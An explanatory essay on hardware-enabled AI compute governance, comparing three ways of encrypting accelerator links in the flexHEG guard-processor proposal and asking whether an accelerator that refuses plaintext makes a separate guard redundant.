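# Whether link encryption makes an external guard processor redundant with controls built into the AI chip

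## Accelerators, their links and the proposed guard processor

Hardware-enabled governance is a set of proposals to build checks on AI use into the chips that run AI. Chips are a natural place for these checks because frontier AI needs them in very large numbers and only a few firms can make them. The field is young. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorted 20 mechanisms by feasibility and found that the ones a treaty would need most were the least mature.

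One proposal, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), puts a guard processor next to the AI chip, where it can inspect and block the chip's data traffic. Its designers also want to encrypt the links between chips. But a chip that handles the encryption properly may already be doing much of the guard processor's job.

### The accelerator and its links

An accelerator is a chip specialised for AI computation, which is mostly multiplying large matrices. NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs and Google's TPUs are the best-known examples. The circuits sit on one or more dies, each a single piece of silicon. The dies are sealed in a unit called the package, usually with stacks of memory beside them, and a circuit board carries the packages along with their power supply and connectors. The tools an attacker needs depend on which of these parts they target. A technician with ordinary equipment can reach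 many of the wires on a board, but altering the logic inside a die probably takes something like a focused ion beam machine.

Data moves in and out of an accelerator by several routes. In NVIDIA's H100, the usual example in this literature, model weights and intermediate results sit in high-bandwidth memory (HBM) inside the package. NVLink, NVIDIA's own connection, links the accelerator to others nearby. PCIe, a general standard, links it to the host computer that sends it work and to the network interface controller (NIC), which connects the server to the wider data-centre network. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) gives rough bandwidths for each route and estimates the overhead of encrypting all of its traffic.

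| Route on an H100 | What it connects to | Bandwidth | Cost of encrypting everything, as a share of the chip's computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | The accelerator's own memory | about 3 TB/s | about 11% |
| NVLink | Other accelerators | 900 GB/s | about 3% |
| PCIe | Host computer and NIC | 128 GB/s | about 0.5% |

The last column is an order-of-magnitude estimate. It assumes 75 operations to encrypt and authenticate each byte, on a chip that can do 1.98 × 10¹⁵ simple integer operations a second. For NVLink that gives 900 × 10⁹ × 75 ÷ (1.98 × 10¹⁵), or a little over 3% of the chip's integer capacity. Dedicated circuits could probably do the work with less overhead. A guard closer to the die can inspect more traffic but has to run faster, which explains a good deal about where people propose to put one. The load is also growing. NVIDIA's Rubin GPU moves 22 TB/s to and from memory and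 3.6 TB/s over NVLink, according to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72*, so a guard on its NVLink ports would have to handle four times the H100's traffic.

NVIDIA's NVL72 rack, which Petrie and Aarne treat as typical of current installations, holds 72 Blackwell accelerators. NVLink cables connect the accelerator trays to separate switch trays, so that every accelerator in the rack can reach every other. Optical cables run from the NICs to other racks. A second network connects to the internet and storage, and a third is used for maintenance.

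Governance proposals focus on the links between accelerators because large training runs depend on them. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s. Viewed alone, each of those chips would appear to be multiplying matrices, much as it would for any other job. The traffic between them shows that they are running a single large computation. The links are also a point of control, since an accelerator that can neither receive data nor send results is useless.

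### Keys, signatures and locked firmware

A device's root of trust is the small hardware component whose keys and checks all its other security depends on. *EnclaveX* (2026) explains that in the processors cloud companies use for confidential computing, the root of trust is in the chip vendor's hardware, so customers don't have to rely on the cloud company's system software. Secure boot lets a device run only firmware (its built-in, low-level software) signed with an approved key. Rollback protection adds a version number in secure memory and rejects older firmware, which prevents an owner from reinstalling a release with a known security flaw.

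Attestation is a signed statement from a device about its identity and the software it runs. The signing key never leaves the hardware, so a third party can check the statement without trusting whoever passed it on.

Authenticated encryption hides data from outsiders and exposes any tampering with it. The sender attaches a short tag that only a holder of the secret key can compute, and the receiver discards any data whose tag is wrong. AES-GCM is the usual method, and H100s have circuits for it on their PCIe link. StorageReview describes a newer product, NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72 rack, as encrypting every bus, including NVLink.

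Commercial link encryption serves customers who want it on, but a chip owner hoping to escape a guard processor wants it off. The ability to encrypt a link does not stop a chip from working over an unencrypted one, so the commercial feature alone does not solve the problem. Solving it also requires plaintext refusal, a rule that the accelerator will not work over a link that is unencrypted or keyed by an unapproved party.

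### The flexHEG proposal

The idea came from David Dalrymple (davidad) of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, a short memo from August 2024, set two conditions. Even someone capable of sophisticated physical tampering must have no technically viable way to bypass the check and keep the chip working. The people who make the rules must also be able to change them without new hardware.

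The memo's design has four layers. A secure processor checks whether a computation complies with the rules. It receives a set of inputs about what the accelerator is doing, including one from an interlock, a guard component on the data path that instructions must pass through to reach the accelerator. Tamper detection disables the chip if someone breaks in, and an offline power source keeps the detection running when mains power is off.

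Later the same month, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) developed this into a more concrete design in an interim report, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. A secure enclosure holds each accelerator, all its memory and a guard processor, which sits between the accelerator and everything outside the enclosure. They called it the "secure processor"; in 2025 the name became "guarantee processor". If sensors in the enclosure detect a breach, the device wipes its secrets and destroys the accelerator, for instance by blowing many microscopic fuses.

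The guard accepts new rules only if at least k of n named parties have signed them. It could also block the accelerator if the owner skips updates for too long, such as three months. To keep required updates from making the rules ever stricter, owners could always fall back on a minimal ruleset, such as a cap on the number of chips in a cluster.

The team considered putting the guard on the accelerator's own chip but preferred a separate one, which they expected to be easier for outsiders to audit and less disruptive for chip designers. They acknowledged that somebody could intercept accelerators in the supply chain, or tamper with them, and end up with unrestricted chips. A footnote makes an exception for accelerators that are paired by cryptographic keys with a particular guard and cannot run without it. This exception deserves more than a footnote, because it makes the accelerator responsible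 for checking that its guard is there.

The interim report mentions a proof of concept built from off-the-shelf parts for under $5,000 a unit, which was not intended to meet the full security requirements. Forecasting AI Futures' *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* puts early funding at about $4 million in November 2024 and reports a successful demonstration that month.

The fullest account is a three-part series from April 2025, which ARIA commissioned. Its overview, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), changed the meaning of flexHEG. In Dalrymple's original vision, the device would enforce an agreed ruleset by itself. It would report to nobody, and no authority would need to know who owned it or where it was. The overview, which Dalrymple co-wrote, concluded that this was probably out of reach for early versions, because a processor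 cannot observe malicious intent on a chip and nobody could justify that much trust in a device before it had been widely used. It therefore added physical inspections and voluntary reporting, and made enforcement optional.

The second part, on engineering, allows the interlock to be a block on the accelerator die, a chiplet (a small separate die) beside it, part of the memory, or a separate component. Petrie and Aarne favour the NIC for outside developers, because a third party could modify or replace it without redesigning the accelerator. The third part, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), deals with treaties. A later essay from the think tank IFP kept the same main components and proposed a three-year, $30 million programme to build them.

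### Proving and preventing

With enforcement optional, the guard processor has two possible purposes, and they make quite different demands on it.

Verification means proving to somebody else how a chip was used. For example, a developer may want to show that training a model took less than a certain amount of computation. Each guard counts the operations that went into an intermediate result and attaches a signed receipt when the result moves to the next accelerator, where the next guard adds its own count. At the end, the guards can combine the receipts into a single claim that the total was below the threshold, without revealing the exact figure or anything else about the model.

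Enforcement means preventing some uses. The guard keeps the same count but blocks any operation that would take the total over the limit. An owner can also choose to accept a rule that they cannot remove for a fixed period, and others can check that the rule is in place.

If a chip escapes its guard processor, a verification scheme may still detect it. Petrie and colleagues describe a kind of compute accounting in which an operator shows that the receipts for all known workloads add up to the data centre's full capacity. A chip that stops producing receipts leaves a gap in the accounts, which can be investigated as long as the verifier knows the chip exists. An enforcement scheme has no such fallback, because it has already failed if the accelerator works without the guard.

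The adversary matters as much as the purpose. A covert adversary will cheat only if it expects to avoid detection. Petrie and Aarne give the example of Volkswagen, where dozens of employees were involved in technical changes that let cars wrongly pass emissions tests. A company evading domestic rules would have to involve few people, for fear of whistleblowers, and could tamper with only as many chips as it might plausibly report lost. A state secretly violating a treaty could assign hundreds of specialists, but would still risk discovery by inspectors and foreign intelligence services. A tamper-evident enclosure, which shows afterwards that somebody opened it, may be enough against such adversaries.

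An overt adversary, typically a government that has decided to break its commitments openly, does not care whether its tampering is detected. It already has the chips and might assign thousands of experts to them. Once they find a method that works, they can repeat it on every chip. Against such an adversary, the enclosure has to be tamper-responsive, disabling the accelerator before the attacker reaches the guard processor.

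It is doubtful whether any enclosure can do this reliably. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat the best enclosures available now, but cannot say what this would cost per device. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) points out that the threat models behind commercial accelerators exclude physical attacks, so existing commercial protections do not solve the problem either.

### The wire around the guard

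If the guard is a separate chip on the board and does all the encrypting, an attacker who gets into the enclosure without triggering the self-destruct can cut the connections to the guard and wire the accelerator's ports directly to those of its neighbours. The accelerator already exchanged unencrypted data with the guard, so it keeps working when it exchanges unencrypted data with other accelerators instead. It cannot join a cluster of guarded chips, because it lacks their keys, but a few thousand accelerators rewired in the same way can form a cluster of their own.

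Encryption closes this route only if the accelerator refuses plaintext. To do that, the accelerator needs secure key storage, a way to tell an approved partner from an impostor, and secure boot with rollback protection so that the owner cannot remove the rule. These features make up a fair amount of what one would want in a guard processor.

The designers partly anticipated this problem. Petrie and colleagues' 2024 report listed as open research questions whether to combine the guard, the encryption hardware and the accelerator in one chip, and how to pair them securely if they stay separate. In the February talk *flexHEG*, Dalrymple (2025) went further, saying that the compliance processor "doesn't need to be on a separate die"; the original design had a separate die because the plan was to demonstrate it with an existing NVIDIA processor. If the accelerator must require encrypted links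 anyway, and can be trusted to do so, it is unclear what the second processor is for.

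## Three ways to encrypt the links, and what each requires of the accelerator

Encryption protects data only between the devices that hold the key, so whether an accelerator has to refuse plaintext depends on which devices hold it. In arrangement A, the guards encrypt the traffic between them, and the accelerators take no part in the encryption. In arrangement B, each accelerator also encrypts the short link to its own guard. In arrangement C, the accelerators encrypt traffic directly to one another, using keys that the guards release.

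A small cluster is enough to compare the three methods. Suppose four accelerators, numbered 1 to 4, are training a model together, and each has a guard with the same number. Accelerator 1 sends updated weights to the other three, which send back their results.

### Arrangement A: the guards encrypt to one another

When accelerator 1 sends weights to accelerator 2, the data first travels as plaintext to guard 1 over a short link inside the same enclosure. Guard 1 inspects it, encrypts it and sends it to guard 2. Guard 2 checks that nobody has altered it on the way, decrypts it and passes the plaintext to accelerator 2. A spy who taps the cable between enclosures gets only ciphertext, but a probe inside either enclosure picks up the plaintext. Only the guards hold keys, and the accelerators may have no encryption circuits.

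The flexHEG interlock uses arrangement A, since it encrypts whatever leaves the enclosure. Petrie and Aarne see an advantage in the interlock being able to treat the accelerator as a "black box". The guard's designers then need little information from the accelerator's manufacturer and can adapt the guard to new chips more quickly.

The drawback of this convenience is that an accelerator treated as a black box can't be relied on to check what is on the other end of its wires. Encryption between the guards keeps a rewired accelerator out of guarded clusters, but only the enclosure keeps an accelerator attached to its guard. If the interlock is a block on the accelerator's own die, the plaintext link is wiring inside the silicon and is much harder to reach. If the interlock is a separate component on the board, the scheme is only as strong as the enclosure.

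The enclosure may also have to be large. NVLink traffic does not pass through the NIC, so a guard in the NIC can't encrypt it. For the NIC to be the only way for data to leave, the enclosure would have to contain every accelerator that NVLink connects, which in an NVL72 means the whole rack. Petrie and colleagues allow several chips to share an enclosure and a guard, but accelerators break down often, and technicians would ideally never open the enclosure. Meta's Llama 3 training run had 466 interruptions in 54 days, and Meta attributed 78% of the unexpected ones to hardware.

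### How the guards agree on keys

Before the links can be encrypted, the guards need to share keys without revealing them to the cluster's owner. Petrie and Aarne set out a protocol for this, which they call encrypted cluster formation. It starts with public-key cryptography, in which anyone can encrypt a message using a device's public key, but only the device's private key can decrypt it. This is too slow for bulk data, so the guards use it only to exchange session keys. Session keys are symmetric, meaning the same key encrypts and decrypts, which is much faster.

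For the four accelerators, the protocol would go as follows.

1. The operator declares which devices will send data to which, using their unique IDs. Here, device 1 sends to 2, 3 and 4, and each of those sends to 1.
2. Each guard reads the declaration and lists the devices it must send to. Guard 1 has three on its list and the others have one each.
3. Each guard obtains the public keys of the guards on its list. It can request them from an external governance system, which returns a certificate of approval along with the keys and may set time or bandwidth limits. Alternatively, it can look them up in a local table without asking anybody.
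4. Each guard generates a random session key and loads it into the circuit that encrypts its outgoing data. Call these keys K1 to K4.
5. Guard 1 encrypts K1 three times, using the public keys of guards 2, 3 and 4, and sends each of them a copy. Guards 2, 3 and 4 send their own session keys to guard 1 in the same way.
6. Each guard decrypts the session keys it has received. It can also check that the senders have approval.
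7. Each guard loads the approved keys into the circuit that decrypts its incoming data.

Guard 1 now has all four keys. Each of the others has its own key and K1.

Step 3 enforces rules about clusters. If the governance system permits at most four devices, it will not approve a fifth, which then cannot read the traffic because it lacks the keys. The step also gives a lot of power to whoever maintains the list of public keys, since a fake device on the list would count as a guard. Petrie and Aarne expect the accelerator's manufacturer to provide the list in most cases. For treaties, they suggest that every party monitoring the factory publish its own list, so that anyone can compare them.

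Each sender uses a single key for all its receivers because AI workloads often send the same data to many chips. Guard 1 can encrypt the weights once and send the same ciphertext to the other three guards. With a separate key for each receiver, it would have to encrypt the weights three times.

This efficiency creates a security risk. An attacker who breaks into guard 3 and extracts K1 can read everything accelerator 1 sends to accelerators 2 and 4, even though guard 3 is not on those links. The attacker can also forge messages from guard 1, because the same key encrypts and decrypts them, and guards 2 and 4 would have no immediate way to tell. K2 and K4 are still safe, since guard 3 never received them. But in a cluster where every device sends to every other, each guard holds all the keys, so one break-in exposes all the traffic.

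Petrie and Aarne suggest that each sender occasionally use its private key to sign a hash, or short fingerprint, of its recent traffic. An attacker with K1 but not guard 1's private key could still eavesdrop but could not produce this signature, so the next check would reveal the forgery.

Some network switches add up results from many accelerators as the data passes through, which speeds up training. If the links are encrypted, such a switch would have to decrypt the data before adding it, so it would need keys and a guard of its own.

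No step in the protocol asks anything of the accelerators. In arrangement A they don't even need to know that a cluster exists.

### Arrangement B: the accelerator and its guard also encrypt

In arrangement B, each accelerator is paired with its guard, for example by permanently storing the guard's public key in the accelerator at the factory. Whenever they start up, the two chips prove their identities to each other and agree on a fresh key for the link between them. Accelerator 1's link key is L1, and accelerator 2's is L2.

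Accelerator 1 encrypts the weights with key L1 and sends them to guard 1. Guard 1 decrypts them, inspects them, encrypts them with K1 and sends them to guard 2. Guard 2 decrypts them, encrypts them with L2 and sends them to accelerator 2, which decrypts them. The weights are readable inside the four chips but not on any wire between them, so an attacker who opens the enclosure and taps the short link gets ciphertext.

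The footnote in the 2024 report by Petrie and colleagues effectively describes this method, in which the accelerator cannot operate without a particular guard. Bypassing the guard no longer works, because accelerator 1 will encrypt its output with a key that accelerator 2 doesn't have.

But this arrangement only works if the accelerators reject any other connection. Many communication systems fall back to an unencrypted connection if they can't set up an encrypted one, so that a fault doesn't stop the work. If an accelerator did this, an attacker could remove the guard, wait for the key exchange to fail and carry on in plaintext as in arrangement A. The accelerator would also have to reject a working encrypted link to the wrong partner, because otherwise the attacker could replace the guard with a chip that follows the same protocol but checks nothing.

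Commercial confidential computing already has a link similar to the one in arrangement B. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes how the driver software on the host computer and the firmware on the GPU agree on a shared key when the GPU starts. The customer then uses the GPU's attestation to check that it is genuine before running any programs on it. In arrangement B, the GPU also has to check that the guard is genuine, and stop working if it isn't.

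Pairing also makes repairs harder. If a guard fails, its accelerator can't be used until somebody authorises a replacement. A procedure for authorising replacements gives attackers another target, because anyone who can misuse it can pair the accelerator with a guard of their choice.

### Arrangement C: the accelerators encrypt to one another

In arrangement C, the guards still carry out the cluster formation protocol, but in steps 4 and 7 they load the session keys into encryption circuits on the accelerators. Accelerator 1 encrypts the weights with K1 and sends them directly to accelerator 2, which decrypts them. The guards handle keys and approvals, but the bulk data doesn't pass through them, so it is readable only inside the accelerators unless somebody also sends the guards a copy.

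If the rules don't permit accelerators 1 and 2 to work together, their guards withhold the keys, and the accelerators cannot communicate. As in arrangement B, this fails if the accelerators will communicate without encryption. It also fails if the owner can supply the keys. In NVIDIA's confidential computing, the customer's driver helps choose the session key, which makes sense for protecting the customer's data. In arrangement C, the customer may be the person the guard is supposed to restrain, so the accelerator must accept keys only from the guard.

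In arrangement C, the accelerators also need to enforce expiry by measuring time or traffic themselves and stopping when they reach a limit. Otherwise, an attacker could cut the guard's connection just after it releases the keys, and the accelerators would continue to use them. In arrangement A, the guard can stop forwarding data when its approval runs out.

Components for this arrangement are already on sale. *Securing UALink* (Neustadter and van der Leest, 2026) describes an encryption circuit from the chip-design company Synopsys for UALink, a recent industry standard for connecting accelerators within a rack. The circuit supports up to 1,024 accelerators. A separate security module derives the keys and loads them into the circuit, much as a guard would, so the circuit does not generate its own root key. The circuit can also replace keys regularly and check that messages are not replays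 of earlier ones. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* calls for accelerators to protect all data on chip-to-chip links to prevent the theft of model weights.

| | A: guard to guard | B: accelerator to guard, and guard to guard | C: accelerator to accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where data is readable | Accelerators, guards and the short links between them | Accelerators and guards | Accelerators |
| Who holds the keys | Guards | Guards; each accelerator has its own link key | Guards and accelerators |
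| What stops a bypass | The enclosure | Pairing and plaintext refusal | Plaintext refusal, and keys that only the guard can supply |
| Encryptions per transfer | 1 | 3 | 1 |

An enclosure is still useful in arrangements B and C because it makes the chips harder to attack. But an attacker who gets through it finds no plaintext on the link between the accelerator and the guard, so they would have to tamper with the accelerator or extract its keys.

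### What the accelerator has to refuse

Refusing plaintext on only one port isn't enough. If an accelerator requires encryption over NVLink but accepts plaintext over PCIe, the owner can send results from one accelerator to another through the host computers. On an H100 this route is about seven times slower than NVLink, which would make some large training runs impractical but smaller ones only inconvenient.

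The accelerator can't refuse all traffic from the host, because it needs the programs and data the host supplies. In arrangements A and B, the host's traffic can go through the guard, which can impose rules on it. In arrangement C, the designer has to decide separately whether to route the host link through the guard or have the accelerator limit how much data it exchanges with the host. Petrie and Aarne face a similar problem in counting the computation used to produce a model. Because an owner could disguise the results of an earlier run as ordinary new data, they suggest recording how much unexplained data comes in and delaying large amounts of it.

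The factory has to test accelerators before pairing them with guards, so they must be able to run without one at that stage, and someone could steal them before they are paired. A designer could reduce this risk by making the chips run only short factory tests until pairing, and by making the switch to normal operation irreversible. The accelerator also needs the locked firmware and protected key storage that any version of the rule depends on.

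Arrangement A requires none of these changes to the accelerator, so it is attractive to an outside developer who can't persuade NVIDIA to redesign its chips. However, it leaves the enclosure as the only barrier to a bypass.

### How AES-GCM works

All three arrangements can use AES-GCM. AES is a cipher that scrambles a block of 16 bytes using a secret key. AES-GCM doesn't apply it directly to the data. Instead, it encrypts a series of counter values to produce a stream of random-looking bits, called a pad, and combines this with the data:

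ciphertext block *i* = plaintext block *i* ⊕ AES(key, nonce, *i*)

The symbol ⊕ means XOR, which flips each data bit where the pad has a 1. Applying the same pad again flips the bits back, so the receiver decrypts by repeating the operation. The nonce is a 96-bit number that must differ for every message.

Each block's pad is independent of the others, so multiple circuits can compute pads in parallel, even before the data arrives. Petrie and Aarne point out that this can reduce the encryption delay to almost zero, though the authentication tag follows slightly later.

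To compute the tag, the sender treats the ciphertext blocks as the coefficients of a polynomial, evaluates it at a secret value derived from the key, and masks the result with another piece of pad. The receiver checks the tag by repeating the calculation. This calculation is harder to divide among parallel circuits. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025) identifies it as the step that prevents AES-GCM from making full use of a GPU's parallelism.

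A sender must never use the same nonce twice with the same key. If it does, both messages have the same pad, and an attacker can cancel it out by XORing the two ciphertexts. The attacker may also be able to work out the secret value behind the tags and forge messages. An owner who wants to defeat a guard might try to force a repeat, for instance by cutting the power so that the counter restarts from zero. Generating a new session key at every start prevents this. Using a single key per sender also helps, because only one device encrypts with each key and only one counter has to stay accurate. An attacker could also record a valid message and replay it later. To prevent this, Nertney and Mandakolathur describe receivers that keep their own count and reject anything out of sequence.

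Authentication matters more for governance than for ordinary privacy. The owner of a cluster often knows exactly what data its accelerators are sending, because the training run is its own. The owner can XOR this known plaintext with the ciphertext to recover the pad, then use the pad to encrypt any other message of the same length. Without authentication tags, the receiver would accept the forged message. Neustadter and van der Leest describe encryption as mandatory and authentication as optional in UALink's security scheme, but a governance scheme would have to make both mandatory.

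### What the encryption costs

The estimates of about 3% of an H100's computing power for NVLink, 11% for memory and 0.5% for PCIe all assume 75 operations per byte. AES with a 256-bit key runs 14 rounds of about four operations each, which Petrie and Aarne round to 50 operations per byte. They add 25 for authentication, which they assume takes half as much work as encryption.

The formula printed for PCIe mistakenly uses the memory bandwidth of 3,000 GB/s, which would give 11% again. The correct PCIe bandwidth of 128 GB/s gives the stated 0.5%. The 2024 report also gives about 3% for NVLink, but it assumes 60 operations per byte for encryption and leaves out authentication.

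These figures are rough, and probably too low for encryption in software. Petrie and Aarne assume a speed that the H100 reaches only when multiplying matrices, in circuits poorly suited to AES. They may also underestimate the time authentication takes. They assume that AES-GCM takes 1.5 times as long as encryption alone, but *A High-Throughput AES-GCM Implementation on GPUs* (2026) found that it took between 1.72 and 4.89 times as long, depending on the GPU. The highest ratio would raise the NVLink estimate from 3% to about 11%. The estimates work better as a guide to how much extra circuitry a chip might need, which is partly how Petrie and Aarne present them.

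By NVIDIA's figures, NVLink bandwidth doubled with Blackwell and again with Rubin. At 75 operations per byte, encrypting Rubin's NVLink traffic would therefore take the equivalent of 14% of an H100's computing capacity.

Newer accelerators have dedicated circuits for encryption. A reply in the NVIDIA forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* says that Blackwell encrypts NVLink traffic at or near the link's full speed. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared each workload on a server with eight B200 GPUs, with confidential computing on and off. Calculations ran at practically the same speed and power consumption did not rise, but communication added overhead.

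Encryption reduced the bandwidth of direct transfers between GPUs by 11% to 18%. For operations in which several GPUs combine their data, Asad and Grunseid report a loss of about 10%, but the speeds in their table correspond to a loss of 13% to 16%. Encryption slowed small transfers more. A short write from one GPU to another took 14.5 microseconds, compared with 3.7 without encryption.

How much this matters depends on the workload. Asad and Grunseid found that a well-configured server lost about 1.5% of its throughput when running a large language model on four GPUs, and 3% on eight. The loss on eight GPUs rose to 14% when the model wrote only short replies, because the GPUs exchange a lot of data while processing the prompt and little while generating each word. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* reports losses of 1% to 7.5% on the newer B300.

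Encrypted training on eight GPUs took 11% longer per step for one model and 13% longer for another, which Asad and Grunseid attribute entirely to encrypted communication. With a lower-precision number format, the increase was 24%. As a rough guide, Petrie and Aarne suggest that developers might accept a 1–2% increase in cost in typical circumstances, 5% to satisfy regulations, and 20% with high-level support. By that standard, encrypted training on current hardware would need high-level support.

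The overhead of encryption for a very large training run is still unknown. Asad and Grunseid measured a single server, but large runs also depend on traffic between servers. NVIDIA's confidential mode blocked direct transfers between the NIC and GPU memory on their system, so this traffic would have to go through the CPUs, over an encrypted path limited to about 10 GB/s per GPU. A newer standard for connecting devices securely should let this traffic bypass the CPUs once the hardware and drivers support it.

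Petrie and Aarne also propose a scheme that takes less computation, for guards that can't encrypt everything. Every block carries something that looks like a tag, but on average only one in *N* is genuine, and the receiver checks only some of those. A secret shared by both ends determines which ones. If one block in 100 has a genuine tag and the receiver checks half of them, an attacker who alters 100 blocks has a 61% chance of escaping detection, but one who alters 1,000 has less than a 1% chance. The scheme doesn't keep the data secret, and Petrie and Aarne warn that the uncertainty about detection makes the system's security much harder to reason about. It might still be enough for plaintext refusal, because an unapproved partner has no key to produce valid tags and would almost certainly fail the first check.

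In arrangement A, the guard needs enough encryption circuitry for all the traffic it handles. Current NICs can encrypt up to 100 GB/s, far below what NVLink carries. Arrangement B is the most demanding of the three because the guard has to decrypt and re-encrypt every byte, and a message goes through three encrypted links instead of one. If each link added as much delay as Asad and Grunseid measured on NVLink, a short write would take about 36 microseconds, nearly ten times as long as without encryption.

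In arrangement C, the accelerators encrypt the link traffic, using circuits that confidential-computing customers already want. The guard exchanges only keys and approvals. A standard hardware security module would be fast enough for this, according to Petrie and colleagues' 2024 report. Arrangement C therefore has the cheapest guard, but it also relies most on the accelerator.

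## The argument that the external processor becomes redundant

If link encryption stops a bypass only with the accelerator's help, an accelerator that can give this help may not need a separate guard at all. Written out as premises, the argument is:

1. A guard can constrain only the traffic that has no way around it.
2. Encrypting the links closes the way around only if the accelerator refuses all other traffic.
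3. To refuse reliably, the accelerator needs protected keys, authenticated firmware and no side entrances, such as a PCIe port that accepts plaintext.
4. An accelerator with all of these could enforce the rules itself.
5. A separate guard therefore adds only rules that can be updated and a chip that outsiders can audit separately.

Nobody seems to have published the whole argument, but parts of it have appeared. The 2024 warning by Petrie and colleagues about intercepted accelerators, which excepts paired ones, is roughly premise 2. They also listed how far to trust the accelerator as an open question. Dalrymple's remark that the compliance processor doesn't need its own die is close to the conclusion, but he wasn't reasoning from encryption. Some people discussing flexHEG online have favoured a verifier on the GPU's own chip because they expect tamper-proof enclosures to be hard to build.

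Premises 2 and 4 are the most doubtful.

### Keeping the guard in the path without plaintext refusal

Premise 1 is hard to dispute, even for a guard that doesn't touch the data. Petrie and colleagues suggested that a guard could also enforce rules by throttling the accelerator's power, but an attacker who can reach the wires can connect a different power supply. The guard has to control something the attacker can't get elsewhere.

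Premise 2 is true of encryption, but encryption isn't the only way to keep a guard in the path. In arrangement A, where only the guards encrypt, the enclosure keeps them there and the accelerator refuses nothing. If nobody could open the enclosure without destroying the accelerator, the argument would fail here, because nobody would have to trust the accelerator to enforce rules.

Enclosures of this kind exist for cryptographic coprocessors, which are small chips that store and use secret keys. When Petrie and Aarne wrote in April 2025, four devices held the top physical-security rating under FIPS 140, a US government standard. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, although an older IBM coprocessor had been broken. Accelerators are harder to enclose because they give off so much heat, up to 1,200 watts for NVIDIA's B200. The enclosure has to release that heat while keeping probes out,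 perhaps by passing air through metal foam or coolant through a heat exchanger. States can probably defeat even the best existing enclosures, so this answer to premise 2 is convincing only for weaker attackers.

Another response to this argument is to make the accelerator depend on something that only the guard can release. Petrie and Aarne consider doing this with a physically unclonable function, a circuit that derives a secret key from the physical irregularities of an object. Here the object could be a conductive mesh in the enclosure wall. At start-up, the guard would measure the mesh, derive the key and decrypt the accelerator's firmware. Cutting the mesh would change the measurement and destroy the key. Without firmware the accelerator can't work over any link, encrypted or not, so it never has to check what is at the other end of the link.

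But the firmware is normally the same on every device. Petrie and Aarne point out that a sophisticated attacker would need to obtain it only once to unlock all of its accelerators, and that a single rogue employee of the manufacturer could leak it. Secure boot wouldn't help, because the leaked copy would carry the manufacturer's signature. Petrie and Aarne also suggest withholding the tuned coefficients that an accelerator needs to run properly. If these differ from chip to chip, leaking one set does little damage, but anyone who obtains the tuning procedure can work out the rest.

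Deriving the key may take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks, so the enclosure would also need faster sensors. An accelerator that is already running has its firmware loaded, so an attacker who gets in without interrupting the power might be able to keep it running.

The obvious fix for the leak is to encrypt the firmware separately for each device and have the accelerator reject copies meant for other devices. But the accelerator then needs a protected key and a rule that can't be bypassed, which is premise 3 again. Withheld firmware therefore relies either on keeping one valuable secret indefinitely or on much the same features as plaintext refusal.

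Withholding works better when the rules concern a particular model. In their 2025 overview, Petrie and colleagues propose encrypting trained weights so that only approved devices can decrypt them. An accelerator wired around its guard would still work, but it would have no model to run. Encrypting the weights doesn't stop the owner from training a new model, because the owner supplies the code and data and can generate the random starting weights. The weights are also vulnerable to a single leak, and Aarne and Petrie note that compromising one device may be enough to extract a powerful model.

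### Chips that never receive a guard

An enclosure protects only the accelerators inside it. With a separate guard, the factory finishes the accelerator before mounting it beside the guard. Anyone who diverts the chip between those steps gets a working accelerator without having to defeat any tamper protection.

A guard on the accelerator's own die mostly avoids this. Petrie and Aarne observe that the mask, the template used to print the accelerator's circuits, would also print the guard, so a thief could not take the accelerator without the guard at any stage. Leaving the guard out would require a different mask, and so the manufacturer's cooperation.

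This favours putting some control on the die, but the guard itself can stay external. A chip's refusal to accept plaintext would also be set by the mask used to make it. A stolen accelerator that works only with an approved partner is of little use to a thief, provided its factory-test mode is limited enough.

If the accelerator has neither, the job falls to supply-chain oversight. Aarne and Petrie propose cameras in the factories, on-site staff from each major bloc, tamper-evident packaging and thorough testing of a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in 1,000. If an attacker slips in 1,000 compromised devices, the chance that the sample includes at least one is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. With 5,000 devices it is over 99%. Sampling can't find compromised accelerators that are diverted before they reach the testers, so someone also has to count the chips.

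Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, think counting AI chips is feasible for now. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC dominates the advanced packaging that frontier accelerators need, and only three firms make high-bandwidth memory, so there are few places to watch. They would track every chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to its installation in a monitored facility. They concede that acquiring enough chips illicitly, for example during transport, gets easier as fewer are needed.

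None of this binds a state that can make its own accelerators. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that such a state could gradually leave an agreement by going back to chips without guards, and it could equally omit a built-in guard or plaintext refusal. For accelerators already in use, Aarne and Petrie suggest a census based on manufacturers' records, after which they hope some could be recalled and retrofitted. A retrofit can't add circuits to a finished die, so the practical choice for these chips is between an external guard and new firmware.

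### A link gate and a rule engine

Premise 4 assumes that an accelerator that can refuse a connection can also enforce the rules. Enforcing the rules is a very different job, because the accelerator would have to decide whether to allow a connection, not just carry out a decision it is given.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a circuit that could serve as the gate. This "security block" generates a random number and accepts only a licence signed for that number. It checks the signature against a public key wired into the chip, then permits a fixed number of operations before it needs another licence. The block could control a switch that routes data packets, so that data stops moving when the licence runs out. Each block uses fewer than 40,000 transistors. The paper does not cover how the authorities decide whether to grant a licence, and it leaves licences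 for specific workloads to future work.

The security block also suggests that premise 3 is slightly too strong. The block runs no firmware and stores no secret, because its key is public and an attacker gains nothing by reading it. A chip could therefore have a fairly reliable form of refusal without containing anything that could evaluate a rule.

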